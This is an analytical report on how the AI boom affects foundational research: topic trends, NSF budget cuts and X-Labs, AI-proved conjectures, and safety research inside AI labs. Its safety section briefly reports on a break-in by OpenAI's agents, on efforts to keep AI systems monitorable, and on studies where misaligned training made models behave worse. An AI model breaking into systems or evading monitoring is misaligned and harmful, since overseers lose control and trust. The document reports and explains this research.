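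At the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on several traditional problems, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intends, levelled off or declined. Researchers may have left because language models had made many of these problems much easier, leaving less to do. New subjects also appeared, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its answers. Papers on it rose from 27 in 2024 to 100 in 2025. This work is largely foundational, and it would hardly exist without the boom.

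Evidence on general machine-learning theory is less encouraging. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. The five topics that declined fastest were all in general machine learning and included classical statistical inference, the theory of fairness and the training of deep networks. These declines would be an absolute loss of published work. Graph learning was also among the five, but Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in papers on graph neural networks. Such disagreements suggest that the results depend a good deal on which conferences researchers include and how they sort the papers.

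In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much vocabulary randomly chosen pairs of papers shared, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at a nearly constant rate, while mathematics and physics barely changed. The trend began well before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021, so it is hard to attribute to language models alone.

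The apparent narrowing of computer science does not prove that AI research narrowed, for two reasons. AI makes up a growing part of computer science, so two random papers are more likely to both be about AI, even if AI research itself is becoming more varied. Computer science papers have also adopted more uniform section headings, which can make them look more alike. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases from biomedical papers, most of the apparent narrowing in that field disappeared, but they did not make the same correction for computer science.

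Together, the later studies support the claim that research became concentrated on deep learning and then on language models, but they provide only limited evidence that researchers have abandoned other foundational subjects.

### Company laboratories turn towards products

For some years, the large technology companies paid researchers to work on general methods and let them publish the results, much as Richard Nelson had predicted firms with many product lines would. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google's competitors could use the design too, and OpenAI built ChatGPT with it. Google had paid for research that benefited a competitor, which was the problem Nelson and Arrow had described.

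In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its internal reviews and could delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. The company replied that its updated policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. A six-month delay does little harm to foundational knowledge if the paper then appears. The greater risk is that researchers stop proposing projects they don't expect to be able to publish.

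DeepMind has also broken up the team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. 爱范儿, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company reassigned most of the original authors within a year and that almost a quarter of the full-time core authors left Google. One of the prizewinners, John Jumper, joined a team working on AI for programming before leaving for Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google's AI research for science, said that the science team had broadened its work without changing direction and was still studying proteins, genomes and enzymes. Companies normally move people off a project that has succeeded, so the main evidence of a turn towards products is the move to programming.

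Meta, Facebook's parent company, made more direct cuts. In October 2025 it eliminated about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in FAIR, the fundamental research group that LeCun had founded, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, the head of the division, told staff that smaller teams would make decisions faster and give each person more responsibility. LeCun left soon afterwards to found a company that would pursue a different approach to AI. Meta's choice of which teams to cut suggests fairly clearly that it put its main models ahead of fundamental research, though its stated reason was efficiency and the total doesn't show how many foundational researchers lost their jobs.

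Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher at OpenAI, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. The Financial Times then reported that other senior staff had left as the company concentrated on ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, responded that long-term foundational research remained central and used most of the company's computing power. Outsiders can't check this claim, which depends largely on whether OpenAI counts training its next general-purpose model as foundational research. Such a model is both a general method and a future product, so training it is closer to Pasteur's use-inspired research than to Bohr's pure research.

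These cases show that some of the companies have changed what they reward, but they are weak evidence that total spending on open-ended research has fallen. AI companies have grown so much that they could be spending more on such research than before, even if it gets a smaller share of their budgets. They don't publish the figures that would show whether spending has fallen.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

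The strongest evidence against a general decline in foundational work comes from the companies. In autumn 2026, their models proved several of the most important open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which are among the subjects furthest from commercial products.

On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. The proof shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which almost none can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It follows that even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods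 is also NP-hard for many practical problems, such as scheduling.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs show that, unlike the determinant, the permanent of a matrix cannot be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. The permanent is the same sum of products as the determinant, but without the minus signs.

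All three proofs have versions that a computer can check, and they appear to contain new ideas. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof contains a completely new construction. Under the OECD's definition, the spending might count as product development because of the companies' motives, since hard theorems are a good way to test and advertise a model. But the knowledge is as foundational as any in the field, and anyone can use it. Commercial funding can produce such work, and in these cases the hype around AI helped pay for the computers.

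University researchers had posed both problems. Leslie Valiant introduced VP and VNP in the late 1970s while working at Edinburgh, and Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 as a doctoral student at Princeton. Over the following decades, other academics worked out why the questions mattered and which approaches failed. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which of the resulting problems to give their models. Famous conjectures suit a company because a solution attracts wide attention and a computer can confirm it. Success is harder to recognise when the work is developing a new theory or finding a question nobody has asked.

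The companies' duplicated work on VP ≠ VNP suggests that they are drawn to the same famous problems, though mathematicians often compete to solve them too. The theorem is no less valuable for that, since academics had already identified these conjectures as central.

Abbes and Miller (2026), in *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, object more to the companies' control than to the quality of the proofs. They compare AI-generated proofs to an occupation by a foreign power that extracts value from mathematics, and ask whether mathematicians must become "mere advisers" to the models and their owners. The comparison is overdrawn, because publishing a proof does not take it away from anyone. But their worry about livelihoods matters for future research, because if universities respond by hiring fewer mathematicians, fewer people will have time to pose questions that companies may not find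 worth answering for another forty years.

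## Public science budgets during the AI boom, 2025–2026

Academics could spend decades on these conjectures because universities and public agencies paid them to. One of the main American agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF), supports basic research and education outside medicine. In 2026 NSF cut hundreds of its basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, although Congress had reduced its budget by only 3%. The cuts became public a month after NSF launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme for independent research teams, some of them working on AI.

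In most earlier booms, foundational research received a smaller share of a growing budget, but during the AI boom several basic sciences at NSF lost money outright. It is much harder to say how much enthusiasm for AI contributed to these losses, because the Trump administration was also trying to shrink the science budget, cancelling grants it disliked, and fighting with several universities.

### What the president requested and what Congress gave

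For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the White House asked Congress to give NSF $3.9 billion, less than half of its 2025 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Michigan Public (2025) reported that the request singled out climate, clean energy and "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences" for cuts but kept funding for AI and quantum information science at existing levels. If Congress had agreed, those two fields' share of NSF's budget would have more than doubled.

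Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion. Most of the reduction from 2024 fell on education programmes, whose funding was cut by 20% to $938 million, according to Physics Today. The account that pays for research stayed at $7,176.5 million, the same as in 2024, though inflation had reduced what that sum could buy.

The White House then asked for a similar cut for 2027, which R&D World put at 55%. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that in November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a modest increase, while its House counterpart backed a 20% cut. Congress had until 11 December to settle the 2027 budget or extend temporary funding.

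| NSF budget | Amount | Change from the previous year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $9.06 billion | none |
| 2026, president's request | $3.9 billion | −57% |
| 2026, enacted | $8.75 billion | −3% |
| 2027, president's request | about $3.9 billion | −55% |
| 2027, House committee | about $7 billion | −20% |
| 2027, Senate committee | slightly above $8.75 billion | modest increase |

In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee said it wanted both to support AI and quantum research and to continue NSF's core research. Congress had protected NSF's total budget in 2026, but it had much less influence over how the agency divided the money.

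### Where the research money went

Mervis revealed the cuts in the journal Science, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, which described an internal memo of 18 June from the head of a unit in mathematics and the physical sciences. The unit's budget for the year was 30% below its 2025 level of about $260 million, and programme managers learned this less than four months before the year ended. Van Deelen (2026) reports that in the memo the unit head also told them to withdraw awards they had already recommended and not to inform the researchers, and that the biology directorate lost $200 million.

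Writing in *IMHO* in December, Joel Widder, who has spent much of his career making the case for NSF, compared the agency's 2026 spending plan with its 2024 budget (Widder, 2026). The research account was the same size in both years, so any increase for one part of NSF required a cut to another.

| Part of NSF | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | −40% |
| Biology | −27% |
| Geosciences, excluding polar research | −22% |
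| Engineering | −17% |
| All six traditional directorates | −$860 million (−16%) |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | +$283 million (+46%) |

The six traditional directorates also include those for computing and for mathematics and the physical sciences. Congress had directed that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell further. A 5% cut would have taken about $270 million from them, so NSF or the White House chose to cut the other $590 million or so against the wishes of Congress. The 5% limit therefore gives an unusually good estimate of what these fields would have received otherwise.

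The $860 million shift is an inexact measure of the loss to foundational research. The engineering directorate funds some applied work, and the technology directorate can fund general methods. Only a third of the money went to the technology directorate. Most of the rest went to polar research, running costs and programmes that span several fields, and some of that may also support basic science.

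The technology directorate's growth also looks larger because its 2024 funding was low. The $901 million it received in 2026 was only 2% more than the roughly $880 million it received in 2023. The traditional directorates had no such recovery, and nearly all of their 17% decline since 2021 happened after 2024.

NSF set up its technology directorate in March 2022, and Congress gave it a legal basis that August. Enthusiasm for AI cannot explain why the directorate exists, because both steps came several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law authorised $20 billion for the directorate over five years and $61 billion for the rest of NSF. An authorisation only permits later spending, and Congress never provided most of the money. For 2026 the law allowed $17.8 billion, about twice what NSF received. Widder argues that NSF carried out the new mission anyway, using money from its older programmes.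 This resembles Van Lente's account of promises that turn into requirements, except that Congress kept the requirement without supplying most of the funds.

The computing directorate, the natural place to fund university research on AI, also lost more than 5%. If NSF was moving money towards AI, it was not doing so by increasing funding for academic computer science.

### X-Labs and the withheld billion

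NSF announced X-Labs on 14 May 2026. It plans to pay perhaps half a dozen teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs as much as $300 million each over six years. The teams will sign contracts that release money as they reach agreed milestones, rather than receive ordinary grants, and will begin with a trial phase of about nine months. According to Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*, the first topics included quantum sensing and AI-driven imaging. NSF later added AI for physical systems.

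Mervis's sources, inside and outside NSF, said they suspected that the agency was cutting its basic programmes to pay for X-Labs. None of them wanted to be named. They had some reason for their suspicion. Congress had provided no money for X-Labs in the 2026 budget, NSF had not said where the funds would come from, and rumours had circulated for months that the agency was holding back $1 billion or more.

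The journal Nature later offered a different explanation. It reported that the White House was withholding $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges, according to *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026). Both explanations could be true, or they could describe the same money under different names.

X-Labs alone probably does not explain the shortfall. Spread over six to ten years, its $1.5 billion is $150 million to $250 million a year, so it could account for a missing $1 billion only if NSF was setting aside at least four years' costs at once. NSF might do that if it feared smaller budgets later, but no official has said so.

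Officials have neither confirmed the link nor clearly denied it. NSF declined to comment to *Science* in June. At a hearing that month, Republicans on the House Science Committee said NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with previous years. In July a committee member asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants. Kratsios said he was not aware of the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). On 1 December Widder wrote that NSF had still not explained the cuts.

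Expectations about AI are part of the argument for X-Labs. In an interview in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), X-Labs head Adam Russell said that nobody knows how superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will affect research. He asked whether anyone founding a science agency today, with superintelligence on the way, would design it as Congress designed NSF in 1950. Because of this uncertainty, he wants NSF to have more ways of funding research and to fund teams as well as projects.

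But AI seems to have added urgency to an idea that already existed. Russell traced it to earlier proposals for "focused research organizations", independent teams that build a tool or dataset too large for one university laboratory. Erwin Gianchandani, who runs the technology directorate, stressed foreign competition and getting discoveries to market.

It is unclear whether X-Labs will neglect foundational research. Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's governing board, told Mervis that she objected to the programme's applied focus because new technologies depend on the discovery research that NSF exists to support. Kratsios said in NSF's announcement that X-Labs would open new lines of inquiry. A new scientific instrument would count as a general method, regardless of who later sells it. The milestones are a greater concern, because a team that must satisfy its sponsor after nine months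 has a reason to avoid questions that might take many years to answer.

### Cuts that began before X-Labs

NSF was making fewer grants well before it announced X-Labs. By 21 May 2025, funding for new grants was 51% below its ten-year average, according to a New York Times analysis that EHN's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets* summarises. The administration had also cancelled more than 1,600 existing grants worth about $1.5 billion, as much as X-Labs will spend over its lifetime. The cancelled grants mostly concerned science education and diversity. According to Scientific American, a report by Senator Ted Cruz had alleged that NSF awarded 3,483 grants to projects promoting diversity, equity and inclusion, but Democrats on the House Science Committee said the analysis had major flaws.

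Mid-year grant counts overstate the eventual loss because NSF makes many of its awards late in the year. By mid-September 2025 the agency had made 8,600 grants, compared with more than 10,000 at the same point in each of the four previous years. The final drop in grants for 2025 was therefore much smaller than the May figure suggested.

The same thing happened to some extent in 2026. In June, NSF had made about half as many awards as a year earlier. By mid-September it had made 6,200, 28% fewer than a year earlier, and had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). More than a third of the fall from 10,000 awards had therefore happened by September 2025, before X-Labs existed. These counts come from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants. Its co-founder, Scott Delaney, understood from contacts at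 NSF that the agency had effectively finished making awards for the year.

Some of the missing money may just be delayed. NSF did not have to return unspent funds to the Treasury at the end of fiscal 2026, so it could still spend them on research. But it could also spend them on X-Labs or the Grand Research Challenges, and researchers who needed a grant in 2026 would still have lost a year.

Disputes with universities did some damage but explain little of the overall fall. NSF terminated about three-quarters of Harvard's research grants, and a federal judge ruled the terminations illegal in September 2025. In 2026 NSF stalled 33 proposals from researchers at four universities or their collaborators, according to a list described in Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*. The White House denied targeting the four universities. Approving all 33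 proposals would have closed only about 1% of the gap between 2025 and 2026.

NSF was on course to make fewer awards in mathematics and the physical sciences than in any year since the 1980s, but the losses varied widely by field. Compared with the 2021–2024 average, the number of grants had fallen by half in astronomy, more than 40% in materials research, and more than 30% in chemistry and mathematics. Physics lost only about 13% of its grants, but its funding fell further because the average award shrank. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't easily account for this pattern. Materials research is useful for making computer chips, and mathematics underlies machine learning, yet both lost a much larger share of their grants than physics did.

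The shift towards AI is clearer in research on school education. In September 2025 NSF roughly halved its funding for research on how schools teach science and mathematics. It also cut the largest available grant from $5 million to $750,000 and refocused the programme mainly on AI (Klein, 2025, *Trump Administration Slashes STEM Education Research Grants*). Someone studying how children learn fractions would have had less funding to apply for and a new reason to include AI in the proposal. The administration was already cutting education research, so the focus on AI probably affected who received the remaining money more than it affected the size of the cut.

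Junior scientists are likely to suffer most. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that an ordinary NSF grant mainly pays junior researchers. NSF has also ended its postdoctoral fellowships for Earth scientists. The economist Joshua Rosenbloom of Iowa State University pointed out that universities can use their reserves to keep people on through a temporary shortage, but have less reason to do so when they cannot tell whether it is temporary. A count of established professors would miss much of the loss, as in the AI downturn of the 1990s.

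NIH did better than NSF in 2026. By 12 September it had committed $32.8 billion and was on track to match the previous year's $35.3 billion. Both agencies operated under the same president and during the same AI boom, so decisions specific to NSF must explain much of its decline.

### A Golden Age report and the Genesis Mission

On 21 July 2026 Kratsios published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a plan to change how the government funds research. He argued that higher spending had not produced more breakthroughs, and that the system favoured elite universities over individual scientists with bold ideas. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that he recommended faster reviews, lower payments for universities' overheads, and more support for start-ups and independent teams such as X-Labs. He also wanted "golden tickets", which would let a reviewer recommend an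 unconventional proposal that a panel might reject.

Some of these ideas could help unfashionable foundational research, as the Canadian programme did for neural networks. But the administration also proposed letting political appointees choose which applications receive federal funding, and thousands of scientists objected. Appointees may have even less patience with research that produces no visible results within one presidency.

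Kratsios made AI central to the plan. The White House had announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025 without a defined budget. The mission is intended to double the productivity of American research through AI, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*. It would include AI models trained for particular sciences, large datasets and automated laboratories.

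The day after the report appeared, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other federal agencies. Scientific American does not report each agency's share or the spending period, so the annual cost to NSF is unknown. Kratsios also told the committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

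Because the AI commitment is growing while the total budget shrinks, funding for other research has to fall. This makes crowding out more likely than it was during the 1980s AI boom, when basic and applied funding both rose. The $5 billion may overstate the change if agencies count existing AI projects towards it, as they did with existing research in the first year of the nanotechnology initiative.

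Some of the money redirected toward AI might still fund foundational research. A biologist who uses an automated laboratory to learn how cells divide is still doing basic biology. The loss would fall on subjects with little data for a model to learn from, and on researchers whose methods do not need AI. Measuring that loss would require comparing the questions that agencies funded before and after the Genesis Mission, because a mention of AI in a grant's title would be weak evidence of it.

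### The instruction to favour foundational research

Alongside the report, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued a memorandum on research priorities for fiscal 2028. They told agencies to shift spending towards foundational research and to put the physical sciences ahead of the life sciences. Many of the administration's priorities, including AI and nuclear fission, depend on physical science and engineering, whose share of federal research spending has declined. In this case, enthusiasm for AI is a reason to fund some foundational work, though it puts biology funding at greater risk than physics funding.

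NSF responded quickly, inviting applications in August for more than $1.5 billion in foundational research, including both "basic and use-inspired inquiry". The next month Brian Stone, the agency's acting head, said NSF was "redoubling our commitment to foundational research". According to Stone's *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), applicants for discovery grants under the agency's new approach will not have to address the later development of their ideas, which would remove some of the pressure to promise practical uses.

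The expected number of grants is less encouraging. In calls for proposals published that August, NSF expected to make over 30% fewer awards in every field of mathematics and physical science except physics, where it expected 10% fewer. These estimates depend on what Congress decides. NSF could also make fewer, larger awards without reducing total funding, but the shrinking physics grants of 2026 give little reason to expect that.

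The memorandum sets priorities for agencies' 2028 budgets, so the 2026 cuts do not prove that officials have ignored it. Even if officials follow it, foundational research could get a larger share of a smaller budget and still lose money, as it would have under the president's 2026 request for nanotechnology.

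## Long-horizon safety research inside AI companies

Unlike NSF's budget, the research budgets of the leading AI companies have grown so quickly that even a small share can be a large sum. Foundational work there depends mostly on how executives divide the money and computing power. Safety research for future AI systems is a useful test of those choices, because companies have publicly promised to do it and it may earn them nothing for years.

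### Safety for current products and for later systems

Product safety work deals with systems that a company is selling or about to sell. Staff test a model before release, monitor what it does and build filters against misuse, such as requests for help making weapons.

Long-horizon safety work deals with problems researchers expect in future AI systems. For example, companies commonly train chatbots by asking people which answers they prefer. This stops working once a system writes programs too complicated for anyone to judge, so researchers need another way to tell good work from bad.

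Commercial pressure favours product safety because a failure in a current product can lose customers within days, and a release date gives the work a deadline and a budget. Research on how to supervise systems that do not exist yet has neither, and its results would also help competitors, which is the problem Nelson and Arrow described.

The boundary between long-horizon research and product safety moves over time. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to choose between short clips of its attempts. Five years later, OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT. Long-horizon research can therefore become valuable to a company. A shift towards product safety can also mean that a problem has arrived sooner than researchers expected.

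### OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) calls the team the company's "chief basic research bet" and distinguishes its work from efforts to make ChatGPT and other current models safer. OpenAI also planned to share the results widely and to help make other companies' models safe.

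The team had four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, and then run many copies of it. The team needed to train the system on tasks that people find hard to check, and look for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network. It then needed to test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected them.

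OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. The promise was ambiguous, and one person familiar with the team told Kahn that nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). The table shows three readings that this person considered possible, assuming for illustration that the equipment OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year.

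| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

However the pledge is read, it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would buy later. If the company's computing power tripled every year, by 2026 it would have 27 times as much as in 2023, and even on the most generous reading the team would get less than 1% of that.

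Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it an ordinary quarterly allocation and routinely refused its requests for more. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That share could fit the early years of the table's last row, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, before the larger share was due.

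The team did produce some research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger system, as people might one day have to. They used a small model to label examples, trained a larger one on those imperfect labels, and measured

recovered share = (A − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the small model's accuracy, A is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the small model, and S is the larger model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If these are 60%, 72% and 80%, the larger model has recovered 60% of the gap. GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2 and the training encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Kahn reports that a lack of computing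 power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Why the team broke up

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. He also urged the remaining employees to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024).

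Commercial pressure was probably not the only cause. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company soon rehired him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the firing. Another said it had existed from the beginning, which fits commercial pressure better than revenge for the vote. Kahn gives no figures for other teams' requests, so chips may have been short throughout the company. But OpenAI had publicly promised this team a share and chose not to deliver anything close to it while the team existed.

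Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on later models to testing models in development. Their response is the clearest sign that OpenAI's leaders wanted a different kind of safety research. They also had a scientific reason, since theories about unbuilt systems can be badly wrong and experiments on real models can correct them.

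OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence its design more easily, but they no longer have a separate budget that outsiders can compare with what the company promised.

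In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The original pledge had been for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", although OpenAI had expected several teams to contribute. Under Altman's wording, filters and monitoring for current products could count towards the total, so OpenAI could keep the 20% figure while devoting little computing power to the research that the pledge first described.

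Fortune (2024) reported that by that month at least eight more safety researchers had left, including Burns and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told the magazine that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of human-level AI. His estimate depends on whom he counted, and he had lost trust in the company's leaders.

OpenAI lost more from these departures than the field did. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, to work on alignment. Sutskever started a company that promised to avoid ordinary products until it had built a safe superintelligence. Schulman said his reason for leaving was not a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, so his departure does not confirm Leike's complaint.

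### OpenAI's safety research after 2024

OpenAI closed other teams whose names suggest long-horizon safety work. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness group, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reported that the company had also closed its mission alignment team in February 2026. That seven-person team had promoted OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Closing it was a poor sign for the company's attention to its mission, but not a loss of technical alignment research.

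Technical research continued, including OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which examines whether AI systems learn to misbehave from stories about AI systems misbehaving. Tice and colleagues (2026) had found that training a model on invented documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AI might improve it. They had not tested whether the effect held in the largest models, persisted after later training in reasoning, or appeared when a model acted as an agent in realistic settings, and OpenAI's researchers took up those questions. This is research into general methods, although the results could soon be useful in a product.

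Other recent work is closer to the products. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* also presents LASER, a method for choosing the most informative conversations for safety tests. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* page featured a system for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and new protections for teenagers. Product safety work gets more publicity because users need to know about it, so these announcements don't show how OpenAI divides its staff.

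In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems, a project that looked beyond any single release. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and denied that safety concerns were the reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Neither side has published enough to settle why they were fired. The three also said their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to speak openly, which could be true even if OpenAI was right about the rules.

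A month later OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This gives outsiders better access to current systems but does not replace a team with years to work on future ones.

In 2023, the most ambitious idea of OpenAI's Superalignment team was to build an automated researcher specifically for alignment. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Part of its case is that such a system could also do alignment research. But the system OpenAI is now building can also make its models more capable, and the company has not said how much of the system's time will go to safety.

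In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, gave a related reason for continuing. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is plausible, but it makes safety research very hard to distinguish from ordinary development, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities could help with defence.

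### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) sets out a range of research because the company did not know how hard alignment would be. The research includes work on how to supervise systems that people cannot easily check, how models generalise from their training, and how to interpret trained networks.

Anthropic has continued its interpretability research through several generations of its products. In 2023 its researchers studied a small one-layer network using a sparse autoencoder, which tries to break a network's activity into separate, understandable features. In 2024 they applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was selling, and extracted millions of features.

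Interpretability research now has short-term uses too. Anthropic, for example, has used it to examine models before release. Such uses make the research easier to justify to managers, but they may also tie researchers to the release schedule.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on techniques that can fit into current AI development, because the company wants safeguards ready whenever they are needed. The paper says that slower research is also worth funding, such as the science of deep learning and mathematical methods for proving that software behaves correctly, but it presents the nearer focus as appropriate for a company building advanced AI. On that view, much of the slower work would need support from elsewhere.

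The company's interpretability team also changed direction. In 2025 it reported that simpler detectors recognised harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and it moved people off work on the autoencoders. That December, the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to problems on which it could measure progress with current models. The disappointing experiments are enough to explain this change, though it looks commercial. Anthropic had pursued more ambitious interpretability under similar commercial pressure, so that pressure does not make the change inevitable.

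Staff figures are sparse. In 2024 Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote that Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. They gave no headcount, but together these increases would make the team about 90% larger. The team included people who tested models for dangerous abilities, so most of the growth could have been in testing.

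### Frontier models, computing power and pay

Anthropic's main argument for building advanced models is that some serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human ability. To study those problems, researchers would need access to such systems, which cost more than universities and most charities can afford. Commercial success pays for the models, the computers to run experiments on them, and salaries that keep skilled people from leaving.

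The published research partly supports this. Burns and colleagues needed permission that only OpenAI could give to train GPT-4, and Anthropic could study the inside of Claude 3 Sonnet because it owned the model. OpenAI's work on invented documents also covered large models that Tice and colleagues had not tested.

But that study began with a question outsiders had already investigated. Similarly, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described sparse autoencoders for small, openly available language models in September 2023, shortly before Anthropic published its work on a one-layer network. Access to the best models seems to matter more for testing whether an idea works at full scale than for having the idea.

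Commercial success also doesn't guarantee that safety researchers can use the chips it pays for. OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get enough chips, even though the company was one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world. Its researchers competed for them with people whose experiments might improve the next product. A university would have offered far fewer chips, so the team may still have been better equipped at OpenAI than it would have been elsewhere.

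Pay is unlikely to limit a small research team. Suppose 25 researchers earn $2 million a year each, about what the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned in 2021. Their combined pay would be $50 million a year, about a thousandth of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion in late November 2026. Computing power is harder to spare, because chips running a safety experiment cannot serve customers or train another model at the same time.

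### Losses and training pauses in 2026

OpenAI runs at a large loss even with revenue on that scale. A company losing that much money needs investors to believe in its next products, and research that may pay off in ten years does little to persuade them.

Customers also wanted more computing power than OpenAI could supply. As Siddiqui (2026) reported in September, the company paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of its Astra model.

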